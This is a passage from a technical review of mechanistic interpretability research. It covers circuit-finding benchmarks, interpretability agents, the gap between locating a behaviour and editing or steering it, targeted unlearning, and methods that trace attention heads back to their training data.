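| Method | Known circuit (AUC, higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (distance, lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (distance, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Same, gradient averaged between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
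| Same, gradient averaged between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Attribution patching with averaged gradients did best overall. The learned mask, which is optimised to keep the model's behaviour with few connections, was close behind where it was practical to run. Patching each connection measures exactly what attribution patching estimates, yet it did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is partly because it was too slow to run on as many examples. The method also tests one connection at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Random scores should average 0.5 on the known circuit, so their result of 0.44 is a sign that small differences in that column mean little.

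In the second track, researchers propose an algorithm for the task, and a method has to find where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables. For example, the algorithm might add 17 + 25 by carrying the one to get 42. Nothing is carried in 30 + 47, so copying the carry variable from that sum into the first should change the answer to 32. The metric is again interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such interventions after which the model gives the predicted answer.

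Distributed alignment search, which learns a linear map for each variable, came first. The other methods learned to select from a fixed set of parts: neurons (here any single number in a layer's activations), SAE features or principal components. The simplest baseline swapped all of a layer's activations at one token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average accuracy across layers was:

| Method | Position of the right option | Letter of the right option | Carried one |
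|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77% | 94% | 54% |
| Selected neurons | 66% | 86% | 47% |
| Selected SAE features | 58% | 80% | 38% |
| All activations | 46% | 77% | 35% |

The first two columns show results for the multiple-choice questions about a fact in the prompt. SAE features were no better than neurons on these questions or on the benchmark's other tasks. Alignment search's lead is unsurprising, because it learned new directions from the proposed algorithm. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer, because the same procedure selected both. Like AxBench, it tests variables that someone had already named, not the discovery of new ones.

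Scores for the carried one were low, and in Gemma 2 2B every method was at chance. Mueller and colleagues say that these models may have no such variable, or may store it in a non-linear form. Because the benchmark has no answer key, it can't distinguish a method that failed to find the variable from one that was right not to find it. A compiled network that carries the one would be known to contain the variable, so a method that didn't find it there would have failed.

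### What improved the scores

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two for finding variables.

Combining methods worked well for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from three versions of attribution patching and a learned mask initialized with such scores. On the task of choosing between names in GPT-2 Small, this gave a performance ratio of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for attribution patching with gradients averaged between inputs and 2.30 for patching each connection. Another team recalculated the scores on resampled examples and discarded connections whose effect changed sign. Its distances were among the lowest on most tasks, but the improvements were usually only about 0.01 because the existing methods were already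 close to zero. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, its distance was 0.45, much worse than the 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

A performance ratio of 2.43 means that, averaged over all sizes, the circuits favoured the right answer more than twice as strongly as the full model did. The circuits contain components that help with the task, but they describe the full model's behaviour poorly.

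Non-linear maps brought substantial gains for variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm, so these gains need careful interpretation. MIB offers some protection because its private test for the names task uses names absent from the public data.

### Agents that explain circuits

After researchers find a circuit, someone still has to work out what each component does. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave this job to an agent built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components. For each component, it proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments such as activation patching, and wrote new prompts to test them. It repeated this until it settled on an explanation, using an average of 14.2 tool calls per component.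 Claude then grouped the components that seemed to do the same job.

Haklay and colleagues ran the agent on six circuits that human experts had already explained, and had GPT-5 match each of the agent's explanations to a published one. The agent often agreed with the experts, but so did a baseline in which Claude read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments. Some agreement could also be due to chance. One circuit has only two published descriptions, so a random match would be right half the time.

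The published explanations aren't always reliable enough to grade an agent against. Experts had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A judge who relied on the published label would have marked the agent's finding as an error.

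Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit for choosing between names, without giving it any data, it listed individual heads and their functions. During the experiments, it never mentioned recognising the task and rarely used the published terms. Its explanations also contained mistakes, so they didn't look memorised. For another circuit, it could guess a plausible algorithm from the task alone.

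To measure how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with shuffled ones:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

Accuracy fell sharply when α was above 0.7, so the agent can't have been relying on memory alone. Below 0.7, accuracy barely fell, either because the agent could still detect the pattern through the noise or because it was using memory.

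As an alternative to published answers, they proposed swapping the weights of two attention heads and measuring how much the model's predictions change. The predictions should hardly change if the heads do the same job, so a smaller change means the heads are closer. A grouping scores well, on a scale from −1 to 1, if heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. On the task of choosing between names in GPT-2 Small, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. The score doesn't depend on published answers, but it measures only the grouping, so an agent could describe every head wrongly without lowering its score.

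To address memorisation, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 networks from InterpBench and left out the well-known task with names. They labelled 163 components with one of five roles, such as combining two values or moving information between positions. Their agent chose the right role for 67% to 79% of the components, depending on the language model behind it. Always choosing the most common role would be right for 44%. The agent's written descriptions of components did less well, averaging 0.25 to 0.59 out of 1.

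The agent's descriptions of whole tasks were right for up to 83% of the networks, but an agent can often describe a task without understanding the mechanism. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their fixed procedure of observing, proposing and testing. Claude Code described the tasks as accurately as their own agent with the same language model, but it intervened on a component in only 15 cases. In 4 cases it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

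### Whether success carries over to ordinary models

Gupta and colleagues defend simple test networks by arguing that a method which can't find the right circuit there won't give faithful results in a large language model. This is a reasonable default, but the results in MIB don't fit it well. Patching each connection did worse than random scores on the known circuit, but about as well as any other method on GPT-2 Small. The GPT-2 score may overstate how well patching works, since that test also uses patching. Even so, the tiny gradients in InterpBench suggest that a method can fail on a test network because of how researchers made the network.

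Good results on test networks don't reliably predict good results on a language model either. Khan and colleagues also ran their agent on ten components of Llama 3 8B that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers. In the test networks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had produced the best descriptions, narrowly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Llama, human raters judged only one of Gemini's ten descriptions correct and seven wrong, while they judged eight of Claude's correct and none wrong. Gemini had often treated a component as a cause of the answer because its activity contained information about the answer.

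Gemini had little chance to make that mistake on the test networks, because Khan and colleagues gave it only components that belonged to the circuit. The Llama list included redundant components, which carried the answer but weren't needed to produce it. Ten components in one model are a small sample, and the reference descriptions came from the researchers' own interventions, so this wasn't a test against a fully known mechanism.

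Each network in InterpBench also performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues didn't test SAEs on their networks because there were too few features to learn. In a language model, the same neuron may help with contracts, emails and software licences, and researchers can't use a network with only one task to test whether a method would detect this.

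## Whether locating a behaviour shows where to change it

Developers usually look for the components behind a behaviour because they want to change it. If a language model reveals a private address, an obvious fix is to find the component responsible and edit its weights. This assumes that the best place to change a behaviour is where the network normally produces it. Researchers have often used the same assumption in reverse, by editing a component and taking a change in behaviour as evidence that the component normally produces that behaviour.

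### Tracing and editing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed one method for locating a fact in a model and another for editing it. The first, causal tracing, is activation patching with random noise as the corruption. For the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, the clean prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown". The corrupted run adds noise to the representation of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. A third run keeps the noise but restores the clean activation at one layer and one token. Repeating this run for every layer and token maps where information about the fact passes through the model.

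Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They therefore proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

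Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, changes the weights of one of these blocks. An MLP block has a matrix *W* that turns its neurons' activations into its output. ROME treats the activations as a key, *k*, and the output *Wk* as the value stored under that key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes three steps:

1. Find the key. Put various short random texts before "Space Needle", record the neurons' activations at its last token each time, and average them to get *k*\*.
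2. Find the value. Search for an output *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Store the new pair by replacing *W* with

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the changes to their outputs small. If *C* were the identity matrix, the output for another key *k* would change by (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) × (*k*\*·*k*)/(*k*\*·*k*\*). A subject for which that fraction was 0.1 would receive a tenth of the change made for the Space Needle, and a subject whose key was perpendicular to the Space Needle's would receive none.

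On a set of 10,000 facts, ROME raised the rate at which GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer from 22.2% to 99.8%. But ordinary further training of a single layer raised it to 99.6%, so a high success rate on the edited sentence is weak evidence for ROME's account of how the model stores facts.

### Changing a fact from somewhere else

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a particular fact shows which layer to edit. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already completed correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside the early and middle layers that developers normally edit, for example in layers 16 to 20. For each fact, they used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers, one at a time. The rewrite score measures how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability an edit achieves:

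rewrite score = (*p*\_after − *p*\_before) / (1 − *p*\_before).

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 therefore scores 0.5.

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score after editing was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. If tracing showed where to edit, the correlation should have been positive. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

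These percentages slightly overstate the result. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had few failures to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer's poor results. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

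The clearest relationship appeared in a task called Fact Forcing, which adds the same noise to the subject as causal tracing does, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. Tracing added about 3 points in this task, compared with at most 1.5 in the others. The relationship was statistically significant, but a developer would still have done better to ignore the tracing results and edit the same early or middle layer for every fact.

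Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing concern different questions. Tracing measures where a model carries information about a fact during a run, whereas editing requires knowing where a change would best alter the answer. Because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, an edit in one place can outweigh what the model stores in another. If the blocks in layers 16 to 20 together favour "Seattle" over "Paris" by 4 logits, an edit at layer 6 that favours "Paris" by 7 will outweigh them, even though their weights haven't changed. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle MLP block could store any fact. Hase and colleagues aren't certain of this explanation, because other work had found that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that where information enters does matter.

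The noise that causal tracing adds is unlikely to be the whole problem, because Hase and colleagues got similar results when they located facts by setting activations to zero, although Zhang and Nanda found that causal tracing's peak in the middle of GPT-2 XL almost disappeared when they replaced the subject's name instead of adding noise. Hase and colleagues also say that tracing has been useful more broadly, because it pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Their experiments covered short English statements of fact and models of up to 6 billion weights, so the results might differ for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

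### Steering a sign error

Besides editing weights at a location, a developer can steer the model by changing activations there while it runs. One preprint, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026), tested this on sign errors in mathematics. In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B calculated a determinant as 323 instead of 83 because it wrote one minus sign where it needed a plus. Every later step followed correctly from that mistake.

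The study collected 3,253 right and wrong solutions from five open models to problems on determinants and integration by parts. It located the choice of sign with the logit lens, which treats each layer's activations as if they were the last layer's and reads off the logits the model would give. An error's location was the layer where the logit for the sign the model wrote exceeded the logit for the other sign by the most. Depending on the model and the task, 70% to 100% of errors were located in the last quarter of the network.

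Next they subtracted a "minus" direction from the activations at a few late layers and counted how many wrongly written minus signs became plus signs. A random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923. On determinants, the results for the minus direction were:

| Model | Errors that peaked in the last quarter | Minus errors that steering changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 28% |
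| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 35% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 34% |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 3% |

The location was most consistent in Phi-4, which was also by far the hardest model to steer. It gave the same result on integration by parts, where all of its errors peaked late and steering changed 4% of them. About 15 of its late layers contributed to the sign, and the wrong sign typically led by 17.8 logits. Replacing the outputs of the 15 layers that contributed most with their averages reduced that lead by only 1.34 logits.

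The location in this study is very coarse, because it is only narrowed to a quarter of the model, which in Phi-4 is ten layers. It is also correlational, because the logit lens changes nothing in the model, and correct signs usually peaked late too. Ablation would not have predicted which models resist steering. When Agarwal and colleagues ablated the direction in all the chosen layers at once, the effect was close to zero in both Phi-4 and Mistral, although Mistral was among the easiest models to steer.

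The paper's explanation is that layers which always push towards a minus are easier to steer than layers which amplify a choice already made. This doesn't fit the results well, because steering changed more errors in Llama than in Qwen on both tasks, even though Llama's last layers were the clearest amplifiers and Qwen's were the clearest source of a fixed minus.

Steering also changed correct answers. In Llama, the dose that corrected wrong minus signs in determinants changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of the 72 correct plus signs. The direction represented "minus" but not whether a minus was correct. A developer who tested steering only on the errors would have missed this damage.

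### Trying a small intervention first

If a location doesn't predict the effect of an intervention, a developer can try a weak version and see what happens. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, compared the two approaches on 3,000 items from public question sets. For each item, they found directions in the activations of Qwen3-1.7B that separated statements with the right answer from statements with a wrong one. They then pushed the activations along each direction at several strengths and measured the change in

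*m* = log *p*(right answer) − log *p*(wrong answer).

Each intervention was tested on questions about the target fact, closely related questions and unrelated ones. An intervention counted as clean if it changed the target answer by more than a set threshold without damaging the other answers. The thresholds were based on the effects of random directions.

The task was to predict the effects of pushes at strengths 0.25 and 0.5. A predictor given the model's original answers, the method and the layer had an average AUC of 0.686. Adding measurements of the location, such as how well the direction separated the two kinds of statement, raised this to 0.688. Adding the results of a trial push at strength 0.1 instead raised it to 0.848. The advantage remained when the test items came from a dataset or subject area excluded from the predictor's training data. Results were similar for two other small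 models.

Part of this is unsurprising, because weaker and stronger pushes along the same direction will have similar effects unless the network responds very unevenly. The locations may also have been poor, since at layer 7 the best kind of learned direction moved the target past the threshold for 13.1% of items, compared with 9.5% for random directions. Measurements of where a direction lies can't predict much if most of the directions have little more effect than random ones.

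The trial was still useful when the aim was to weaken an answer. On each of 100 new items, a program used two trial pushes to choose a strength or leave the model alone. It damaged related answers in 1.8% of cases, compared with 6.0% when the same strength was always used. It needed about 2.5 interventions per case, while testing every strength took 26. When the aim was to strengthen an answer, the difference between using the program and leaving the model alone was within the margin of error.

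These results come from one preprint and concern the relative probability of two given answers. When the models wrote freely, the interventions did not reliably correct wrong answers. The trial interventions were also only a weak guide to the effects of ROME edits, which change the weights, so a developer who plans to change the weights should run the trial on the weights.

### Training only the located layers

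Further training can also be restricted to a particular part of a network. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) tried this on language models that ask unnecessary questions. Each model saw three items and an instruction such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and had to act or ask for clarification. In half the cases only one item fitted the instruction, but the models often asked anyway. A program that knew the right item corrected them, as a human supervisor might.

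A probe trained on these cases gave a direction for "about to ask". In each of five models, changing the activation along this direction at one layer turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions. Random directions at the same layers changed none, but they were tested only at a lower strength. The most effective layer ranged from 55% to 81% of the way through the network, so its position in one model was a poor predictor of its position in another.

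Locating the decision helped to rule out one plausible repair. Better detection of ambiguity would probably not have helped these models, because a second probe showed that the activations in four of the five already marked the request as clear. In the two models where Zavattari and colleagues tested this information by intervention, making the request look even clearer removed at most 1 of 74 questions.

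They then trained each model on the corrections with LoRA, either in a band of layers around the located one or in all layers. To pass, a model had to cut the supervisor's interventions and total workload by at least half, keep nearly all of its justified questions, and do about as well as before on a general test. They repeated the whole procedure up to three times:

| Model | Located layers only | All layers |
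|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | passed 3 of 3 | passed 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | passed 0 of 1 | passed 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3 7B | passed 0 of 3 | passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | passed 0 of 3 | passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | passed 1 of 3 | passed 3 of 3 |

In Qwen, training 3.3 million weights in the located layers reduced the supervisor's workload by 84% to 86%. Training 15 million weights across all layers reduced it by 78% to 86%, but the model stopped asking 11 to 14 of about 100 justified questions, more than the 10 allowed. Restricting the training gave a similar benefit with less damage. The main comparison doesn't include an equally narrow band of layers elsewhere in the network, so the advantage may come from training fewer weights rather than the located ones.

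In most of the other models, the restricted training did worse. Gemma stopped asking questions, even when the request was ambiguous. When Zavattari and colleagues varied the width of the band, Gemma couldn't learn the corrections with 3 layers, learned "never ask" with 8 to 12, and learned when to ask only with 18 of its 26 layers. So even if one intervention within a band controls the decision, the band may be too small to learn the rule the developer wants.

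Before testing more models, the researchers wrote down a rule for predicting where restricted training would work, based on how much the "about to ask" direction overlapped with a direction for the style of the reply. The rule failed on the next model. A revised rule based on the depth of the located layer also failed, and they decided not to fit a third. These results again come from a single preprint, which used an artificial task and five models, chosen from 13 because they sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests.

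### Removing information from where it is stored

The strongest case for localization concerns unlearning, which aims to remove particular information from a trained model. A model can stop giving a private address while its weights still contain it, and a little further training may then bring the address back. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) separates the MLP blocks that look up a fact from the later components that extract the answer, and hypothesises that editing the lookup blocks will be more robust. If the fact still reaches the residual stream, someone may find another way to extract it.

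To test whether the right location helps, researchers need to know where a model stores the information. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the locations in advance. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Using a form of gradient routing, they let each group's details change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

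Boglioni and colleagues measure precision with an AUC, which here is the probability that a weight assigned to the unwanted details gets a higher score for having been changed than a weight from elsewhere. SimNPO, the best of three existing unlearning methods, scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. When they gave a simple method the list of correct weights and let it change only those, it scored 0.915.

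SimNPO suppressed the email addresses almost as well as the method with the correct list, although it hardly distinguished the right weights from the wrong ones. The difference appeared after further training on other people's details. When Boglioni and colleagues then asked for each person's address 200 times, the fewest people's addresses came back with the method that had the list. Many addresses came back with AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME.

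This helps explain why Hase and colleagues found so little benefit from localization even when they erased facts. They measured whether the model still gave the answer, and an edit almost anywhere in the model can change its answer. They also relied on locations estimated by tracing, while Boglioni and colleagues knew the true locations. The right location may matter for permanent removal even if the available methods rarely find it.

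So far, the evidence for this comes from only one study. For phone and driving licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the further training as well as the method that used the list. The two methods also had different training objectives, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of location. And details confined to a random 5% of the weights may be easier to remove cleanly than anything a model learns in ordinary training. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories from ordinary training may not be very localized.

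### What a failed edit shows

A component may help produce a behaviour even if editing it leaves the behaviour unchanged, because other components can also contribute, as in Phi-4, or compensate for the edit, as in the Hydra effect. A failed edit does count against stronger claims. If a behaviour survives the complete ablation of a component, it does not depend entirely on that component for the inputs tested. A failed attempt to retrain the component is much weaker evidence against such claims. Retraining the located layers in Gemma did not teach the model when to ask, but changing one direction in those layers still controlled whether it asked.

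Success can also mislead, because training certain layers may remove a behaviour that those layers did not cause. Zavattari and colleagues first set out to study models that repeated their own question after the user had answered it, which happened in 45% to 67% of cases. The models did this because the program that ran them left their earlier question out of the prompt. Once the program included it, the two models the researchers retested stopped repeating themselves. If the researchers had instead trained some layers to suppress the repetition, it might well have worked, and they could have concluded that those layers were at fault.

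An edit can support a claim that a component is responsible for a behaviour only if it is compared with edits elsewhere. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit at the suggested location doesn't show that edits work better where localization is stronger, that the location is necessary, or that it is the best one to edit. A developer could test this by making edits of the same size in other layers. If those work equally well, the success of the original edit is no reason to think that the chosen component normally produces the behaviour.

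## Tracing a component back to the training data that shaped it

To find out which data shaped a component, researchers need the training data, and preferably checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Interventions on the finished network can't show this. The most direct method would be to retrain the network without one text and see how the component changes. But even a small language model can process a million sequences of text in a thousand training steps, and researchers can't retrain it once for each sequence. They therefore estimate the effect of each text and retrain only a few times to check the estimates.

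### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a network would change if one training example counted slightly more. Suppose training has found weights θ that minimise the average loss. If an example *z* gets a small extra weight ε, the minimum moves by about

Δθ = −ε *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*. The Hessian *H* contains the second derivatives of the average loss, which measure how sharply the gradient changes as the weights move. Multiplying by *H*⁻¹ allows large moves in directions where the loss is nearly flat and only small ones where it is steep. For any number *f* calculated from the weights, the influence of *z* is then

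influence(*z*, *f*) = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).

A positive value means that giving *z* more weight would raise *f*.

For example, a model might have one weight, *w*, which it learns from the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with the loss ½(*w* − *x*)². The best *w* is their average, 3, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so increasing that number's weight in the loss by ε should raise *w* by 3ε. Removing the 6 corresponds to ε = −⅓, which gives an estimate of *w* = 2. The correct answer is 1.5. The estimate is wrong because removing a third of the data is a large change, and the formula is exact only for tiny ones. With a thousand numbers, the estimated shift would be 0.1% too small.

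A bigger problem for neural networks is that the derivation of influence scores assumes training has reached a minimum and the loss is bowl-shaped around it. A network that is still forming a component is far from a minimum, so its influence scores are only rough estimates until someone retrains the network to check them.

### Applying influence functions to one attention head

Researchers usually calculate influence on a network's output, using the loss on a test text as *f* and including all of the network's weights in the formula. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) instead uses an *f* that measures how well one component does a particular job, and includes only the gradients for that component's own weights.

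They studied two kinds of attention head. For induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, they used repeated sequences of random tokens, and *f* is how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the token that came next the first time. After A B C A B, for example, that token is C. For previous-token heads, *f* is the average share of attention the head gives to the token just before the current one.

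In Chen and colleagues' smallest model, 8,192 weights determine where a head attends, and the Hessian for these weights alone has 67 million entries. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which builds the Hessian from a 128 × 128 table for the inputs and a 64 × 64 table for the gradients, then corrects its scale in each direction. They treated the head's other weights as separate blocks, which ignores interactions between the blocks.

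The researchers trained four Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million weights, from scratch on the original data and scored every training sequence used while the heads were forming. For the induction head in the smallest model, they scored 1,024,000 sequences from steps 1,000 to 1,999. They then repeated the training, ignoring the gradients from the highest-scoring sequences (about 10% of the total in most cases) in the deletion runs and inserting extra copies of high-scoring sequences in the augmentation runs.

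Deleting the sequences delayed or weakened the heads, and adding copies made them form sooner. Deleting or copying the same number of random sequences had little effect. The results were similar for both kinds of head in all four models.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether they had just selected text with repeated phrases. They inserted other sequences with the same two- and three-token phrases and similar subject matter and entropy, and these helped induction heads less than the selected sequences did. Scoring sequences only by their effect on the head's attention, and not on its output, also produced a less effective selection. The ranking was stable across random seeds, and the selected sequences scored about ten times lower for most heads that weren't induction heads.

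This is good evidence that the influence scores identify text that helps induction heads form. Much of the highest-scoring text was repetitive and had little meaning, including XML files of colour settings, LaTeX, lists in databases and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". To test whether the structure alone was enough, Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the top 2,000 sequences and write programs that generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the induction score, which measures how strongly a head attends to the token it should copy, from 0.432 to 0.485 in the 14-million-weight model and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest.

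### When a head forms and which head it is

The high-scoring sequences affected when the induction heads formed much more than whether they formed. Chen and colleagues describe these sequences as both necessary and sufficient for the heads to develop, which is a stronger claim than their results support. The models trained with deletions or extra copies eventually reached induction scores similar to those of the others, and an induction head continued to develop even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the sequences while it was forming. The top tenth of the sequences contributed at most half of the total positive influence. A developer who removed the high-scoring sequences to prevent an induction head would probably only delay it.

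The high-scoring sequences were also spread evenly over the training steps, although the heads formed abruptly. Replacement sequences from early, middle or late in this period worked about equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude that small contributions accumulate until a head forms, so no single text or batch creates it.

Repetitive text evidently encourages some heads to learn copying, but in the largest model the data didn't always determine which ones. Changing the training data of the 14-million-weight model changed the induction scores of all its heads by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-weight model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others rose, possibly because they had taken over its role.

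The method also leaves out indirect effects. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so text that improves the earlier head may be crucial to the later one. That text would get a low score if it hardly changed the later head's own weights. Chen and colleagues considered adding up the effects along the whole path, but they say this would add a lot of noise and make the direct and indirect effects impossible to separate.

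The deletion runs also made the models worse at in-context learning (using earlier text to improve later predictions), and the augmentation runs made them better at it. Chen and colleagues present this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. This evidence is weaker than an ablation would provide, because changing the training data affects every component. Repetitive text might also improve in-context learning through other heads, and the paper acknowledges that there may be hidden common causes.

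Calculating the scores on one A100 data-centre processor took 11.6 hours for the smallest Pythia model and 47.3 hours for the largest. It took 80 hours for OLMo-2-1B, which has 1 billion weights, and 384 hours for OLMo-2-7B. Computing time rose about 33-fold from the smallest Pythia model to OLMo-2-7B, which is 500 times as large. But Chen and colleagues didn't retrain the OLMo models, so they didn't test whether the selected text shaped those models' heads. The top sequences, which include word lists, repeated templates and tables of months, look plausible, but so did some saliency maps that didn't depend on what the network had learned.

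The same caution applies to their trial on SAE features. One feature of an SAE for Pythia-70M was associated with LaTeX, and the training text that influenced it most contained LaTeX. Someone could have found similar text by looking up the inputs that activate the feature most. Without retraining, the result adds little evidence about where the feature came from.

### The complexity of a component on chosen data

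Developers may care more about whole sources of training data, such as code or legal documents, than about individual texts. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) measures how complex each attention head is relative to a chosen data source.

Their metric depends on how precisely the component's weights have to be set. Imagine changing only the weights of one head and marking every setting that keeps the loss within *t* of its current value. Let *V*(*t*) be the volume of that region. The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the region shrinks as the tolerance is halved:

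λ = −log₂ [*V*(*t*/2) / *V*(*t*)], as *t* approaches zero.

If the head had a single weight *v* and the loss rose by *v*², the region would have width 2√*t*, and λ would be ½. If the loss rose by *v*⁴, which is flatter near zero, the width would be 2*t*^¼ and λ would be ¼. With two weights whose squares both add to the loss, λ would be 1. A higher λ means more of the head's weights need precise values, and Wang and colleagues interpret λ as the amount of information in the head.

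The coefficient is "refined" because researchers can choose which weights to vary and which data to use for the loss. To study a head's role in code, they vary only that head and calculate the loss on code. Since they can't measure the volume directly, they take many small random steps near the current weights, with a preference for low loss, and calculate

estimated λ = *n*β × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at the current weights).

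The constant *n*β is a setting of the sampling procedure. If it is 30 and the average loss is 0.2 higher at the sampled weights, the estimate is 30 × 0.2 = 6. Like influence functions, this estimate assumes that the network is at a minimum, which is unlikely during training. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that the values are accurate, but they have some reason to believe that the estimates rank the heads correctly.

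Wang and colleagues applied the metric to a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. Early in training, all the heads had similar coefficients, which then diverged. When the researchers grouped the heads by how their coefficients changed over training, the groups matched the heads' roles. Previous-token heads were in one group and induction heads in another. The remaining groups were mostly what the researchers call multigram heads, which memorise common sequences of tokens. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher final coefficients, while heads that followed a simple rule, such as copying, had lower ones.

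The two induction heads, labelled 1:6 and 1:7 for their layer and position, had almost the same coefficient on general text at the end of training, but 1:6 had a clearly higher coefficient on code from GitHub. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that 1:6 was more specialised for patterns common in code. When they ablated each head, the predictions that worsened most for 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters than those for 1:7. Head 1:6 had also formed several thousand steps later.

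The ablation is evidence that the two heads contribute differently, but it doesn't show that code caused the difference. Wang and colleagues say only that 1:6 "may have been significantly influenced by code". The coefficient measures how sensitive the loss on code is to the head's current weights. A head that learned to copy from tables in financial reports might be just as important for code, even if the training data contained no code. Retraining the model without code would be a much stronger test.

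### Susceptibilities

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025) estimates how a component would respond if slightly more of the training data came from a particular source, such as code. Suppose a share *h* of the data comes from that source and the rest from the usual mixture. Let φ be the rise in loss on the usual data when only the component's weights vary. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the expected value of φ changes with *h*, divided by the constant *n*β.

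Researchers don't have to retrain the model to estimate χ, because it equals a covariance over weights near the current ones:

χ = −Cov(φ, Δ*L*) = −(average of φ × Δ*L* − average of φ × average of Δ*L*).

Here Δ*L* is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the usual data. The new source can even be a single token in its context, in which case Δ*L* is the loss on that token minus the average loss. The following invented example simplifies the calculation by using four samples in which only one head's weights vary:

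| Sample | Rise in usual loss (φ) | Δ*L* for token A | Δ*L* for token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

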